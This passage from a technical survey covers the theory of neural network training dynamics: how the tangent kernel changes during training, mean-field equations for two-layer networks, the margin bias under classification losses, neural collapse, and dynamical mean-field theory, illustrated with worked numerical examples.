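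Dyer and Gur-Ari checked this in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. For three choices of σ, the average initial rate of kernel change scaled as the width raised to a power between −1.03 and −0.98, close to the predicted −1. For smooth σ, Huang and Yau proved that the rate is at most of order (1 + t)/N, up to logarithmic factors, for times up to nearly √N. The t term appears because K₄, which is also of order 1/N, can make K₃ grow during training.

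The later tensors are smaller still, with K₅ and K₆ of order 1/N², so the infinite chain can be cut short. Holding K₄ constant gives the kernel's change correctly to order 1/N. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) starts the calculation from the kernel of the actual random network, so the correction only has to cover what changes during training. Dyer and Gur-Ari compared such predictions with networks trained on 20 handwritten digits. The predicted path of a single kernel entry matched wide networks closely and narrower ones reasonably well. Larger datasets are difficult because K₄ has n⁴ entries for n examples, which is 160,000 for 20 examples and a trillion for 1,000.

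Even a small change in the kernel can invalidate the assumption that it is constant. In the two-mode example, a change of 0.01 is 1% of the fast mode's eigenvalue but ten times the slow mode's. The change must be small compared with the smallest eigenvalue that matters for the prediction. If all of K₄'s components along the modes were of size 1/N, Dyer and Gur-Ari's formula would give a final kernel change of about 5,000/N, almost all of it from the slow mode. That change is below the slow mode's eigenvalue of 0.001 only if N exceeds 5 million.

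Huang and Yau's stricter guarantee covers times up to order √(λN), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K/n. To reach t = 1,000, when the slow mode is being fitted, N would have to be about a billion. Both figures are probably pessimistic, since the tensors tend to be smaller along slow modes. Even so, a width sufficient for t = 10 may be far too small for the late phase.

The same sizes explain why late kernel change can appear at times that grow with N. Suppose something holds the residual at 0.1 in a lazy network with N = 10,000. If K₃ stays at its initial size, the kernel takes a time of about 100,000 to change by order one. If K₄ steadily increases K₃, it takes about 1,400. Making the network four times as wide multiplies the first time by four and the second by two. If the residual disappears before then, the kernel does not change by order one.

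Weight decay can act much sooner, because it shrinks the weights at a rate that does not depend on N. In a two-layer network with rectified linear neurons, shrinking all the weights by a factor e^(−λ_W t) reduces the effective output scale from √N to √N · e^(−2λ_W t). If we ignore the gradient from the data, which opposes this shrinkage, the scale reaches 1 at t = (log N)/(4λ_W), which grows only logarithmically with the width and is about 2.3/λ_W for N = 10,000.

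In the mean-field scaling, with the learning rate increased in proportion to N, the factors of N cancel. The kernel can then change by order one in a time of order one, and the later tensors matter as much as K₃. There is no natural point at which to truncate the chain, so predicting the kernel requires tracking the neurons themselves.

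## Following a two-layer network as a distribution of neurons

In the mean-field limit, we track the neurons by tracking the distribution of their weights. In 2018, four groups independently derived an equation for how this distribution changes during training: Mei and colleagues; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Chizat and Bach, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*.

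### Deriving the mean-field equation

Let ω = (a, w) stand for the weights of one neuron and g(ω, x) = aσ(w · x) for its output. With α = 1, the network's output is the average of g(ωᵢ, x) over its N neurons. The slope of the loss with respect to ωᵢ contains a factor of 1/N, which the mean-field learning rate cancels. Each neuron therefore moves at the rate

dωᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(ωᵢ), where Ψ(ω) = (1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ g(ω, xⱼ)

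The function Ψ is a potential that assigns a height to every setting of a neuron's weights, and every neuron moves downhill on it. Where Ψ is negative, a neuron's output tends to have the opposite sign to the residuals, so more neurons with those weights would lower the loss.

All neurons share the same potential at any moment, and they also create it. Writing each residual as output minus target gives

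Ψ(ω) = −(1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ g(ω, xⱼ) + (1/N) Σᵢ U(ω, ωᵢ)

U(ω, ω′) = (1/n) Σⱼ g(ω, xⱼ) g(ω′, xⱼ)

The sum over targets draws neurons toward weights that make their output resemble the target, and the sum of U pushes them away from weights that make them duplicate what other neurons compute. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to particles of a gas.

When N is very large, a density ρ(ω) can replace the list of particles, and the output becomes

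f(x) = ∫ g(ω, x) ρ(ω) dω

Neurons move continuously, so the number in any region changes only when some cross its boundary. The flow of neurons at ω is the density times the velocity, −ρ∇Ψ, and counting what enters and leaves each small region gives the mean-field equation:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ)

Here ∇· is the divergence, which measures net outflow. The equation is nonlinear because Ψ depends on ρ through the residuals. If every training step uses a fresh example, the same equation holds with averages over the data distribution in place of averages over the training set.

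Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two densities is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other. Over a short time τ, the density moves to the one that minimizes the loss plus 1/(2τ) times the squared Wasserstein distance from the current density. Training therefore lowers the loss as much as possible for a given amount of neuron movement.

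### Solving the equation

One small case has an exact solution. Take linear neurons with a one-dimensional input, so that g = awx, and let the target be y = x, with training inputs whose average square is one. If s is the average of aw over all neurons, then f(x) = sx and Ψ = (s − 1)aw. The neurons move at the rates

da/dt = (1 − s)w and dw/dt = (1 − s)a

While s is below one, a + w grows and a − w shrinks, each by the same factor for every neuron. Suppose a and w are independent standard normal variables at the start. The density then starts as a round cloud in the (a, w) plane, with s = 0. Training stretches the cloud along the line a = w and squeezes it perpendicular to that line. As s approaches one, the correlation between a and w rises from 0 to 0.71, and the tangent kernel, here the average of a² + w², rises from 2 to 2.83. If the starting weights were three times as large, the kernel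 would rise only from 18 to 18.1, and training would be nearly lazy.

With d input coordinates, the density depends on d + 1 variables, far too many for a grid, but symmetry can reduce the number. Mei and colleagues trained 800 rectified linear neurons to distinguish two clouds of points in 320 dimensions, whose spreads differed only within a 60-dimensional subspace. All directions inside the subspace are equivalent, as are all directions outside it, so the density depends on four numbers per neuron: its output weight, its additive constant, and the lengths of the parts of w inside and outside the subspace. The network's loss had long flat stretches, and the four-variable equation reproduced them. This is good evidence that the equation can predict plateaus, although the data were highly symmetric and training used each example only once.

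For a single-index target with Gaussian inputs and fresh data, each neuron can be described by three numbers, which are its output weight a, the component of its input weight vector w along the target direction u, and the length of the rest of w. A fixed training set is never exactly symmetric around u, so this description fails for late changes that depend on the particular examples, such as overfitting.

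### When training reaches a global minimum

The loss is a convex function of the density ρ, because the output is an average over ρ and the squared error is convex in the output. Descending the loss would always lead to a global minimum if neurons could jump to any weights, but they can only move continuously. In the extreme case where all neurons start with identical weights, they stay identical, and the network never does better than a single neuron.

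Training stops when ∇Ψ is zero at the weights of every neuron present. A global minimum requires more, because no neuron that is absent may be able to lower the loss either. Chizat and Bach proved that training nevertheless ends at a global minimum if four conditions hold:

- The neurons are 2-homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c².
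- The starting density covers every direction of ω, as a Gaussian does.
- The loss is convex in the outputs, and each neuron's output is a smooth function of its weights.
- The density converges to some limit.

Rectified linear neurons are 2-homogeneous but have a kink, so the theorem applies only to a smoother reparametrization. Another version of the theorem covers sigmoid neurons, whose output is proportional to a but not to w.

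In a later review, Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, gave a short proof. It splits ω into a length ℓ and a direction ζ. For 2-homogeneous neurons, the length changes at the rate

dℓ/dt = −2ℓ Ψ(ζ)

If the density converged to something other than a global minimum, Ψ would be negative for some set of directions. Because the flow only deforms the starting density smoothly, some neurons would always point in these directions, and the slope of Ψ at the edge of the set would keep them there. Their lengths would grow exponentially, so the density could not have converged.

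The same growth law suggests how a plateau can end late. If Ψ = −0.01 throughout such a set, the squared length of its neurons grows like e^(0.04t). If that squared length starts at a millionth of the total, it becomes comparable to the initial total only at about t = 345, and the loss changes little for most of that time. If only one neuron in a million starts in the set, a network of 1,000 neurons will probably have none there and may never leave the plateau.

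The theorem does not specify the time or width needed, and Chizat and Bach could not rule out that the density keeps moving forever. In their experiments, modest widths were enough. With targets generated by four rectified linear neurons in two dimensions, a network of 5 neurons failed to find a global minimum, while networks of 10 and 100 succeeded. Bach and Chizat repeated the test with 100-dimensional inputs and a target network of ten neurons. They trained networks of each width from 30 random starts, and the success rate rose quickly toward one as the width increased beyond ten.

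Mei and colleagues also used the mean-field equation to predict a case where training fails. They chose a σ that dips before it rises and left out the second-layer weights, so the neurons were not 2-homogeneous. They then trained 800 neurons from initial weights of two different sizes. One run ended with a low loss and the other with a high loss, and the mean-field equation tracked both.

### Decay rates near the limit

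Late in training, the mean-field equation becomes almost linear. Suppose the density approaches a limit ρ∞ at which every residual is zero. The exact equation for the outputs still contains the changing kernel K, but K is now close to

K∞(x, x′) = ∫ ∇g(ω, x) · ∇g(ω, x′) ρ∞(ω) dω

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ω. The residual therefore shrinks as in the lazy limit, but with K∞ in place of the initial kernel, so the rates depend on the features the network has learned. In the linear example, the residual eventually shrinks like e^(−2.83t), whereas the initial kernel would predict e^(−2t). If some residuals stay nonzero in the limit, small changes in K also affect the outputs, and K∞ alone no longer determines the rates.

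Velikanov and Yarotsky used this linearization to extend their power laws to mean-field networks. For rectified linear neurons whose limiting density is smooth and falls off quickly, they showed that the small eigenvalues of K∞ shrink with the same power of their rank as in the lazy limit. Feature learning then changes the size of the late loss but not its exponent in t. For a target generated by a wide random network, the predicted loss falls like t^(−3/(d+1)), so reducing it tenfold in four dimensions requires training about 46 times as long.

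This argument fails if the neurons gather at a few points, as they did in the experiments with four-neuron targets. In the simplest such case, all the neurons approach a single point. Mei and colleagues proved that the neurons converge exponentially fast once they are close enough to that point, provided Ψ curves upward in every direction there. Whether the late loss falls exponentially or as a power of t therefore depends on the density that training approaches.

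### Classification and the variation norm

Because the weights never stop growing under the cross-entropy loss, the density has no limit, and neither the global convergence theorem nor the linearization applies. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, got around this by separating the neurons' lengths from their directions. They gave each direction ζ a mass equal to the average squared length of the neurons pointing that way, counting neurons that point elsewhere as zero. For 2-homogeneous neurons, this mass distribution ν determines the output:

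f(x) = ∫ g(ζ, x) dν(ζ)

The total mass grows without bound, but dividing ν by it leaves a distribution over directions that may settle down.

The theorem covers losses with an exponential tail, which shrink like e^(−m) when an example's margin m is large. The margin is yⱼf(xⱼ), where the label yⱼ is 1 or −1. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 1.2 after division by the total mass. When the total mass is 10, the example with the smaller margin counts e² ≈ 7 times as much in the gradient. When the total mass is 50, it counts e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to determine all further movement of the weights.

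Chizat and Bach proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the limit maximizes the smallest margin among all networks with a total mass of one. Their proof assumes that the starting density covers all directions, and that both the distribution over directions and each example's relative weight in the gradient converge. For networks of finite width, Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a stationary point of a margin problem. Vardi points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) that such a point may not even be a local optimum.

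#### Two ways to measure a function

To see what this limit favours, write a function as a weighted combination of neurons,

f(x) = ∫ c(w) σ(w · x) dτ(w)

where τ is the uniform distribution over unit vectors w. Many choices of c can give the same f. The variation norm of f is the smallest possible value of ∫|c| dτ, and the kernel norm is the smallest possible value of √(∫c² dτ).

The two norms have very different values for a single neuron. We can approximate one by setting c = 1/ε on a fraction ε of the directions around it and zero elsewhere. Then ∫|c| dτ is 1 for any ε, but √(∫c² dτ) is 1/√ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.0001 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. A function with a small variation norm can therefore rely on a few well-chosen directions, while one with a small kernel norm must spread over many.

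Up to a constant factor, training both layers maximizes the smallest margin for a given variation norm. A neuron's contribution is then proportional to its squared length, so the total squared weight corresponds to ∫|c| dτ. If only the output layer is trained, a neuron's contribution is proportional to aᵢ, and the total squared weight corresponds to ∫c² dτ. Chizat and Bach showed that the limit is then a kernel support vector machine, the classifier with the largest smallest margin for a given kernel norm. Its kernel is the average of σ(w · x)σ(w · x′) over the fixed, random first-layer weights.

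#### What the experiments found

Chizat and Bach trained networks of 1,000 rectified linear neurons on nine clusters in a 3 × 3 grid, with each cluster randomly assigned to one of two classes. In two dimensions, training both layers produced class boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer produced smooth ones. They then added coordinates that carried no information about the class. Training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer, whether they used 15 coordinates and varied the number of examples or used 256 examples and varied the number of coordinates.

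They also derived bounds on the test error that help explain the difference. If the classes are separated within r hidden dimensions, the bound for the variation-norm classifier grows as the ratio of the data's radius to the class separation, raised to a power of about (r + 3)/2. For the kernel classifier, the power is about (d + 3)/2. With r = 2 and d = 15, the powers are about 2.5 and 9. These are only upper bounds, so the evidence that the kernel classifier does worse comes from the experiments.

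In one experiment, a network that started from very large weights, with a standard deviation of 40, first approached the maximum-margin classifier of its initial tangent kernel, as expected in lazy training. Much later it moved to the variation-norm classifier. Both classifiers separate the training data, so the training accuracy would not have revealed the switch.

#### Assumptions and running time

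Chizat and Bach assumed that the directions converge and left proving this as an open problem. Their main theorem also requires smooth neurons, such as squared rectified linear ones. Their result for ordinary rectified linear neurons needs a further assumption that they describe as arguably too strong.

The theorem also gives no running time, which matters for predicting a real training run. Vardi notes that for a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only like 1/log T after T steps. Halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps in total. Chizat and Bach proved faster rates for two simpler cases, in which training changes only the neurons' lengths or only the output weights. In these cases, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks roughly like 1/√T, but their method divides each gradient by the current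 loss, which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

Stopping early can also change which solution training reaches. Vardi describes certain linear networks in which training until the loss reaches 10⁻¹⁰ still gives the lazy solution if the initial weights are large enough. A tiny training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the network is near the variation-norm limit.

### Neural collapse with mean-field layers

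Theories of neural collapse often leave out the input data. Mixon, Parshall and Pi, in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), treated the last-layer representation of each training example as a free variable. Collapse then follows from the optimization alone, but the model has no representation for new inputs, so it makes no predictions about test performance.

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, replaced the free variables with a mean-field network. Its representation and output are

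h(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) and f(x) = α Wᵀ h(x)

Each aᵢ is now a vector with p entries, so h(x) has p entries too. The matrix W maps h(x) to one score for each of q classes. N goes to infinity while p stays fixed. Wu and Mondelli measured collapse by dividing the variance of h within classes by its total variance. This ratio is zero when all examples in each class have the same h.

#### Why small loss and small gradient force collapse

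Training used the squared error, so a small loss means Wᵀh(x) is nearly the same for all training examples of a class. If p is larger than q, however, h also has components that Wᵀ maps to zero, and these could differ within a class without affecting the loss.

A small gradient rules this out. Weight decay pulls every part of aᵢ toward zero, and the data oppose it only along the directions that W uses. At a stationary point, the ignored components of h have therefore vanished. What remains is approximately

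h(xⱼ) = (1/α) W(WᵀW)⁻¹ yⱼ

where yⱼ lists a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This depends only on the class, so the classes have collapsed.

The bound has one term proportional to the loss and another proportional to the squared gradient norm. Suppose there are ten classes, α = 1, all singular values of W are one and the gradient is negligible. The bound then limits the within-class share of the variance to about 7% at a training loss of 0.001 and about 0.7% at a loss of 0.0001. The gradient term can grow like 1/λ_W⁴, so if weight decay is ten times weaker, the gradient may need to be a hundred times smaller for the bound to guarantee the same degree of collapse.

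Wu and Mondelli then proved that gradient flow with weight decay and a little noise reaches such points if α is large enough. The network fits its data while its weights are still fairly close to their starting values. The loss then stays low, and the gradient eventually becomes small. For any chosen degree of collapse, weak enough regularization achieves it at almost all sufficiently late times.

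This result describes where training ends, but its proof gives no explicit time for the collapse. Ignoring constants, the proof also requires λ_W to be below about n⁻⁶, which is 10⁻¹⁸ for 1,000 examples.

In their experiments, collapse occurred at much stronger weight decay, λ_W = 10⁻⁴. They trained one network on handwritten digits regrouped into three classes, and another on three broad categories of photographs, using features from a pretrained image network as inputs. In both, the within-class share fell to a low value along with the loss and the gradient norm. This fits the bound well, but it is weaker evidence about whether collapse continues after the loss flattens.

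#### When collapse and low test error coincide

Neither the bound nor the convergence proof requires the labels to be related to the inputs. Collapse should therefore also occur with random labels, where no network can predict new labels better than chance, so collapse on the training set is not by itself evidence of generalization.

Wu and Mondelli proved that collapse and low test error occur together when a hyperplane separates each class from all the others with a gap. Their proof assumes sigmoid neurons and two stages of training. The first stage brings the neurons to their global optimum with W fixed, and the second trains all the layers. With high probability, the fraction of misclassified test examples is at most of order (log n)/√n, and the classes eventually collapse. The bound on the test error holds throughout the second stage, even before the classes collapse, so it does not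 depend on the collapse.

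## Following kernels and correlations through training

The mean-field equation follows the weights of individual neurons, which suits a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, each neuron of the second hidden layer has N incoming weights, and a density over N variables is no simpler than the network itself. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) instead follows the signals that reach a neuron. It describes one typical unit of a large random system and replaces the influence of all the others with a random input whose statistics must be calculated. Physicists developed the method in the early 1980s for spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions between their atoms.

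### A typical unit and its memory

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, introduce the method with N units that influence one another through random couplings:

dhᵢ/dt = −(1/√N) Σₖ Aᵢₖ hₖ(t) + jᵢ(t)

Unit i has state hᵢ and receives a small external push jᵢ. The couplings Aᵢₖ = Aₖᵢ are random numbers of order one. We add one more unit, with its own random couplings, and ask what input it receives from the others.

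Part of the answer is what the other units would have been doing anyway. The new unit adds up N states, each multiplied by a coupling that had no influence on that state, and such a sum is Gaussian. The result is a random input u(t). It is not fresh noise at every moment, because u changes slowly if the other units do. Its covariance between two times is the correlation function

C(t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(t) hᵢ(s)

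The rest is an echo. The new unit pushes the others, and they later push back. With N = 10,000, each coupling has a strength of about 0.01, so the new unit shifts every other unit by about 1% of its own size and gets about 1% of that shift back. Both trips use the same coupling, so each echo contains a square and the signs cannot cancel. Ten thousand echoes of size 0.0001 add up to an effect of order one. The response function measures how long such effects last:

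R(t, s) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂hᵢ(t)/∂jᵢ(s)

It gives the average change in a unit's state at time t per unit of push at an earlier time s. With both effects included, the new unit obeys

dh/dt = u(t) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t, s) h(s) ds + j(t)

The new unit is no different from the old ones, so all of them obey this equation when N is large. C and R are averages over units, so the equation also determines the C and R that appear in it. Physicists call this argument the cavity method.

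Functions of two times are useful for studying the late phase. The mean squared distance that the units move between times s and t is C(t, t) + C(s, s) − 2C(t, s). If C(t, t) and C(s, s) are both 1 and C(t, s) is 0.9, this distance is 0.2, although the overall size of the states has not changed. The response function R(t, s) measures how quickly the effect of a push fades. When Bordelon and Pehlevan added a pull of −2hᵢ toward zero to each unit, R fell off like (t − s)^(−3/2) at long delays. Making the delay ten times longer then reduces the effect to about 3% of its earlier value, which is far more than would remain under exponential decay.

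In deep networks too, part of a neuron's own signal returns to it through the shared random matrices. These echoes are why Tensor Programs needs a correction for the backward pass.

### Two limits with the same name

Researchers applying DMFT to neural networks use two limits to answer different questions. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) takes the width to infinity while the training set stays fixed. *The high-dimensional asymptotics of first order methods with random data* (Celentano, Cheng and Montanari, 2021) keeps the number of neurons fixed while the training set and the input dimension grow together.

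| | Wide-network DMFT | High-dimensional DMFT |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to infinity | Width N | Samples n and input dimension d, at a fixed ratio |
| Stays fixed | Training set, training time | Width N, training time |
| Source of randomness | Initial weights | Training inputs |
| Typical unit | A neuron in each hidden layer | The weights on one input coordinate, and one training example |
| Unknowns | Kernels for each layer, pair of examples and pair of times | Correlation and response functions for each pair of times |

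### The wide-network equations

Let hⱼ(t) be the input that a neuron receives from the layer below when the network processes example j. Let gⱼ(t) be the backward signal, which measures how much the network's output would change if hⱼ did, scaled to be of order one. Each hidden layer has two kernels, which are averages over its neurons:

Φⱼₖ(t, s) = average of σ(hⱼ(t)) σ(hₖ(s))

Gⱼₖ(t, s) = average of gⱼ(t) gₖ(s)

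The activation kernel Φ extends the earlier measure of similarity between representations to pairs of times, and the gradient kernel G does the same for the backward signals. Each weight layer's contribution to the neural tangent kernel is the product of Φ from the layer below and G from the layer above, with the two times in each kernel set equal. The tangent kernel determines the residuals, so the two-time kernels for all layers determine the whole course of training.

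In Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory, the typical neuron obeys

hⱼ(t) = uⱼ(t) + (1/α) ∫₀ᵗ Σₖ [Aⱼₖ(t, s) − rₖ(s) Φⱼₖ(t, s)] gₖ(s) ds

where A and Φ belong to the layer below. (Their feature-learning strength γ₀ is 1/α, and they sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, which changes only the unit of time.) The Gaussian input u comes from the initial random weights and has covariance Φ. The term with rₖ adds up what the neuron's incoming weights have learned from every example at every earlier time, and the response function A is the echo through the initial weights. The backward signal obeys an equation of the same form, with kernels from the layer above.

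If α is large, the integral disappears and the neuron receives only its Gaussian input, as in lazy training. At smaller α, the distribution of hⱼ across neurons changes shape. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that in a trained two-layer network with rectified linear neurons, the distribution became lopsided and heavy-tailed, as their equations predicted.

### Solving by repeated sampling

The kernels determine the typical neuron, and the typical neuron determines the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both by repeated correction:

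1. Guess Φ, G and the response functions for every layer, pair of examples and pair of times.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from the guess, and solve the output equation for the residuals.
3. For each layer, draw many random Gaussian paths with the covariances that the neighbouring layers' kernels prescribe.
4. For each draw, solve the neuron equations forward in time. This gives the history of one imaginary neuron.
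5. Average over the imaginary neurons to get new kernels and response functions.
6. Mix the new values with the old ones and return to step 2, until the kernels stop changing.

The new values had a weight of 0.6 in the mixture. Mixing lets the estimate build on samples from earlier rounds, so each round needs fewer new samples. A network with three hidden layers took about 15 rounds.

Step 4 is easy because the imaginary neurons never interact directly. The kernels take most of the memory and computing time. With n examples and T time points, each kernel is an nT × nT matrix, so memory grows as n²T² and computing time as n³T³. For 10 examples and 100 time points, a kernel has a million entries. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 time points, it has a trillion, which fill 8 terabytes at double precision, and the computation takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Training an actual network of width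 1,000 for as many steps on as many examples takes about 10¹². Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving the theory takes less computation than training a network only if the width N is much larger than nT.

Solving the equations through late training takes much more memory and computing time. In the earlier example with two kernel modes, the loss looked flat by t = 10, but the slow mode took until about t = 5,000 to converge. With evenly spaced time points, reaching t = 5,000 instead of t = 10 requires 500 times as many points, and therefore 250,000 times the memory and 125 million times the computing time. Wider spacing late in training would reduce the number of points, but a simple solver still needs steps short enough for the fastest mode.

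Some approximations need less computation than the full equations, but they work best when features change little. One ignores the echo by setting the response functions to zero. Another expands the kernels in powers of 1/α² and keeps only the first correction. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared both with a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1,000, trained on 100 examples at α = 1. Neither matched the network's loss or kernels well, and ignoring the echo underestimated how much the kernels changed. The full equations matched the network over a wide range of α.

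### Linear networks

If σ(z) = z, every signal in the network is a linear function of Gaussian inputs. Its averages then follow from matrix algebra, and no sampling is necessary. For several hidden layers, the kernels are still nT × nT matrices, but updating them in turn usually converges in 5 to 10 rounds. With one hidden layer, the two-time functions drop out as well, leaving three ordinary differential equations:

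dH/dt = −(1/α²)(Kₓ r fᵀ + f rᵀ Kₓ)

dG/dt = −(2/α²) f · r

dr/dt = −(H + G Kₓ) r

The vectors f and r list the training outputs and residuals. Kₓ contains the inner products between training inputs. The activation kernel H starts at Kₓ, and the average squared second-layer weight G starts at 1. The tangent kernel is H + GKₓ.

Suppose first that the inputs are perpendicular and of length one, so that Kₓ is the identity matrix. The residual then always points along the list of targets y, and its length e obeys

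de/dt = −2e √(1 + (Y − e)²/α²)

where Y is the length of y. For large α, e shrinks like exp(−2t), as in lazy training. For α = Y = 1, the rate rises from 2 to 2.83, exactly as in the one-dimensional example that the mean-field equation solved. H changes only along the target, where it grows from 1 to √(1 + Y²/α²), so examples with similar targets get more similar representations. By the time the loss has fallen by 99%, e is still a tenth of its starting value, and about a sixth of the change in H is yet to come.

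*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses this final kernel to study a network that learns one task and then another. The kernel, averaged over a very large first dataset, is the original inner product plus an extra term along the first task's direction. Training on the second task is then a linear problem with that kernel held fixed.

Perpendicular inputs of equal length have no weak directions, so everything happens at about the same speed. The earlier two-mode example is more informative about the late phase. Give Kₓ the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.0005, so that the tangent kernel starts with eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and let the target's coefficients again be 1 and 0.1, with α = 1. A linear network computes f(x) = β · x for some vector β, and the three equations imply that

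G = √(1 + ‖β‖²/α²)

at all times. Fitting a coefficient c along a direction where Kₓ has eigenvalue k requires a component of β equal to c/√k. This is 1.41 for the fast mode and 4.47 for the slow one.

| Stage of training | Loss | G |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.505 | 1 |
| Fast mode fitted | 0.005 | 1.73 |
| Both modes fitted | 0 | 4.80 |

About four-fifths of the growth in G therefore comes after the loss has fallen by 99%. This growth also speeds up the slow mode. The slow part of the residual falls to a tenth of its starting value at about t = 860, whereas it would take until about t = 2,300 if the kernel stayed as it was at initialization. Lazy theory, which assumes a constant kernel, would overestimate the length of this late phase by a factor of about 2.7.

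### How well the predictions have matched networks

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan compared their full solution with trained networks on small datasets. The main test used 10 images from CIFAR-10 and a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons. The theory reproduced the loss curves, the distribution of neuron inputs before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. When they varied the width, the predicted and measured kernels agreed almost perfectly from about N = 500. This is strong evidence that the equations and the sampling method are correct, but we cannot learn much about generalization from ten images.

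They also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Solving the full theory for these networks would have taken too much computation, because each image position acts like an additional example. The 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 pixel image multiply the computing time by about a billion. Instead, they trained networks with 250 and 500 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, and compared the two widths. At a fixed α, the loss curves nearly coincided, and so did the alignment of the last layer's kernel with the labels. In a deeper version, the losses still agreed, but the kernels of the deeper layers depended more on width.

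Agreement between two widths suggests that the networks are near some limit, but it doesn't test whether the DMFT equations give the right values there. In a later, less favourable experiment, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023, *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*) found that finite width substantially changed how fast convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, even after averaging the outputs of many networks.

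One test from 2022 concerns the end of training directly. With weight decay, the influence of the initial weights fades like exp(−λ_W t), so the late network depends only on what training has put in its place. For rectified linear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the outputs settle at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + pλ_W I)⁻¹ y

where K is the final tangent kernel between training examples, k(x) lists its values between x and those examples, and p is the number of layers of weights. This is ordinary regression with a kernel that the network has learned. In the lazy limit, K and the outputs both decay to zero. With a small enough α, they can settle at nonzero values, and two-layer networks of width 1,000 did so, in agreement with the theory. The formula does not give K, however. Finding it still requires following training from the start.

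### Training and test examples in high dimensions

Wide-network DMFT can predict the test loss if the kernels include test inputs, but only for one particular dataset at a time. High-dimensional DMFT gives the typical result for random data with a given ratio n/d. For a single neuron, its equations are

dw/dt = −Γ(t) w(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R_q(t, s) w(s) ds + u(t)

h(t) = h*(t) − (d/n) ∫₀ᵗ R_w(t, s) q(s) ds

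Here w(t) is the weight on a typical input coordinate, h(t) is the neuron's input on a typical training example, and q(t) is the slope of that example's loss with respect to h(t). Γ is the average curvature of the loss. The covariances of the Gaussian inputs u and h* depend on the averages of q(t)q(s) and w(t)w(s). The response functions R_w and R_q measure how an earlier disturbance changes w and q.

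The second equation accounts for the difference between training and test performance. On a new input, the neuron's input would be distributed like h*(t). On a training example, it also includes the integral, which is the accumulated effect of training on that example.

A single gradient step shows the effect. Suppose the labels yⱼ are 1 or −1 at random, independent of the inputs, the inputs have length one, and there are twice as many training examples as input coordinates. With a suitable step size, one step from zero gives a linear neuron the weights w = ¼ Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. The neuron's output on training example j is then ¼yⱼ plus Gaussian noise of variance ⅛ from the other examples. On a new input, the output is just noise of the same variance. The mean squared error therefore falls from 1 to 0.69 on the training set and rises from 1 to 1.13 on new data.

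As the number of examples per coordinate, n/d, grows, the integral in the second equation shrinks like d/n, and the noise u in the first shrinks like √(d/n). Training then approaches gradient flow on the test loss, and the gap shrinks to zero. Celentano and colleagues' result therefore matters most when n and d are comparable.

They proved that the weights and the neurons' inputs converge to the solution of these equations, for any fixed number of neurons with fixed output weights. The input coordinates must be independent, with mean zero and no heavy tails, but need not be Gaussian. The slope q must also be smooth, with a bounded rate of change. *Rigorous dynamical mean field theory for stochastic gradient descent methods* (2022) extends the proof to correlated coordinates, stochastic gradient descent and momentum. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues turned the cavity argument into a proof in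 *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method* (2026). Wide-network DMFT has a less rigorous derivation, but at α = 1 it gives the same limit as Yang and Hu's Tensor Programs.

### Choosing a description

For a two-layer network, wide-network DMFT and the mean-field equation describe the same limit. The echo vanishes because no random matrix lies between two hidden layers, and each neuron's future depends only on its present state and the current residuals. We can then simulate a large sample of neurons step by step without storing their history, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the training time instead of its cube. Tracking the distribution of neurons is therefore the better choice for long late phases in two-layer networks.

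DMFT suits deep networks better than a distributional description does, because the latter has to include how neurons in adjacent layers are coupled. Huang and Deng note that such a description can become complex and numerically demanding, although the number of variables need not grow exponentially with depth. Yao and colleagues also point out that standard mean-field scalings make signals or gradients vanish in deep networks. Wide-network DMFT avoids this by using μP, but it takes so much computation that it is restricted to small datasets or linear networks. For anything larger, comparing trained μP networks of several widths is usually more practical.

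High-dimensional DMFT is the natural choice for studying how performance depends on the amount of data. Its unknowns depend on pairs of times but not on n or d, so a thousand time points require about a million entries per function, however large the dataset. Montanari and Urbani used this version and then let the width grow, which allowed them to separate feature learning from overfitting.

Both versions of DMFT have difficulty with long training times, because each fixes the time before taking its limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan warn that theirs may break down if the number of steps grows even as slowly as log N, or if n grows in proportion to N. In high dimensions, gradient descent takes a time of order log d to start learning some targets. Celentano and colleagues' theorem does not cover times that long, although later work has built on it to study such cases.

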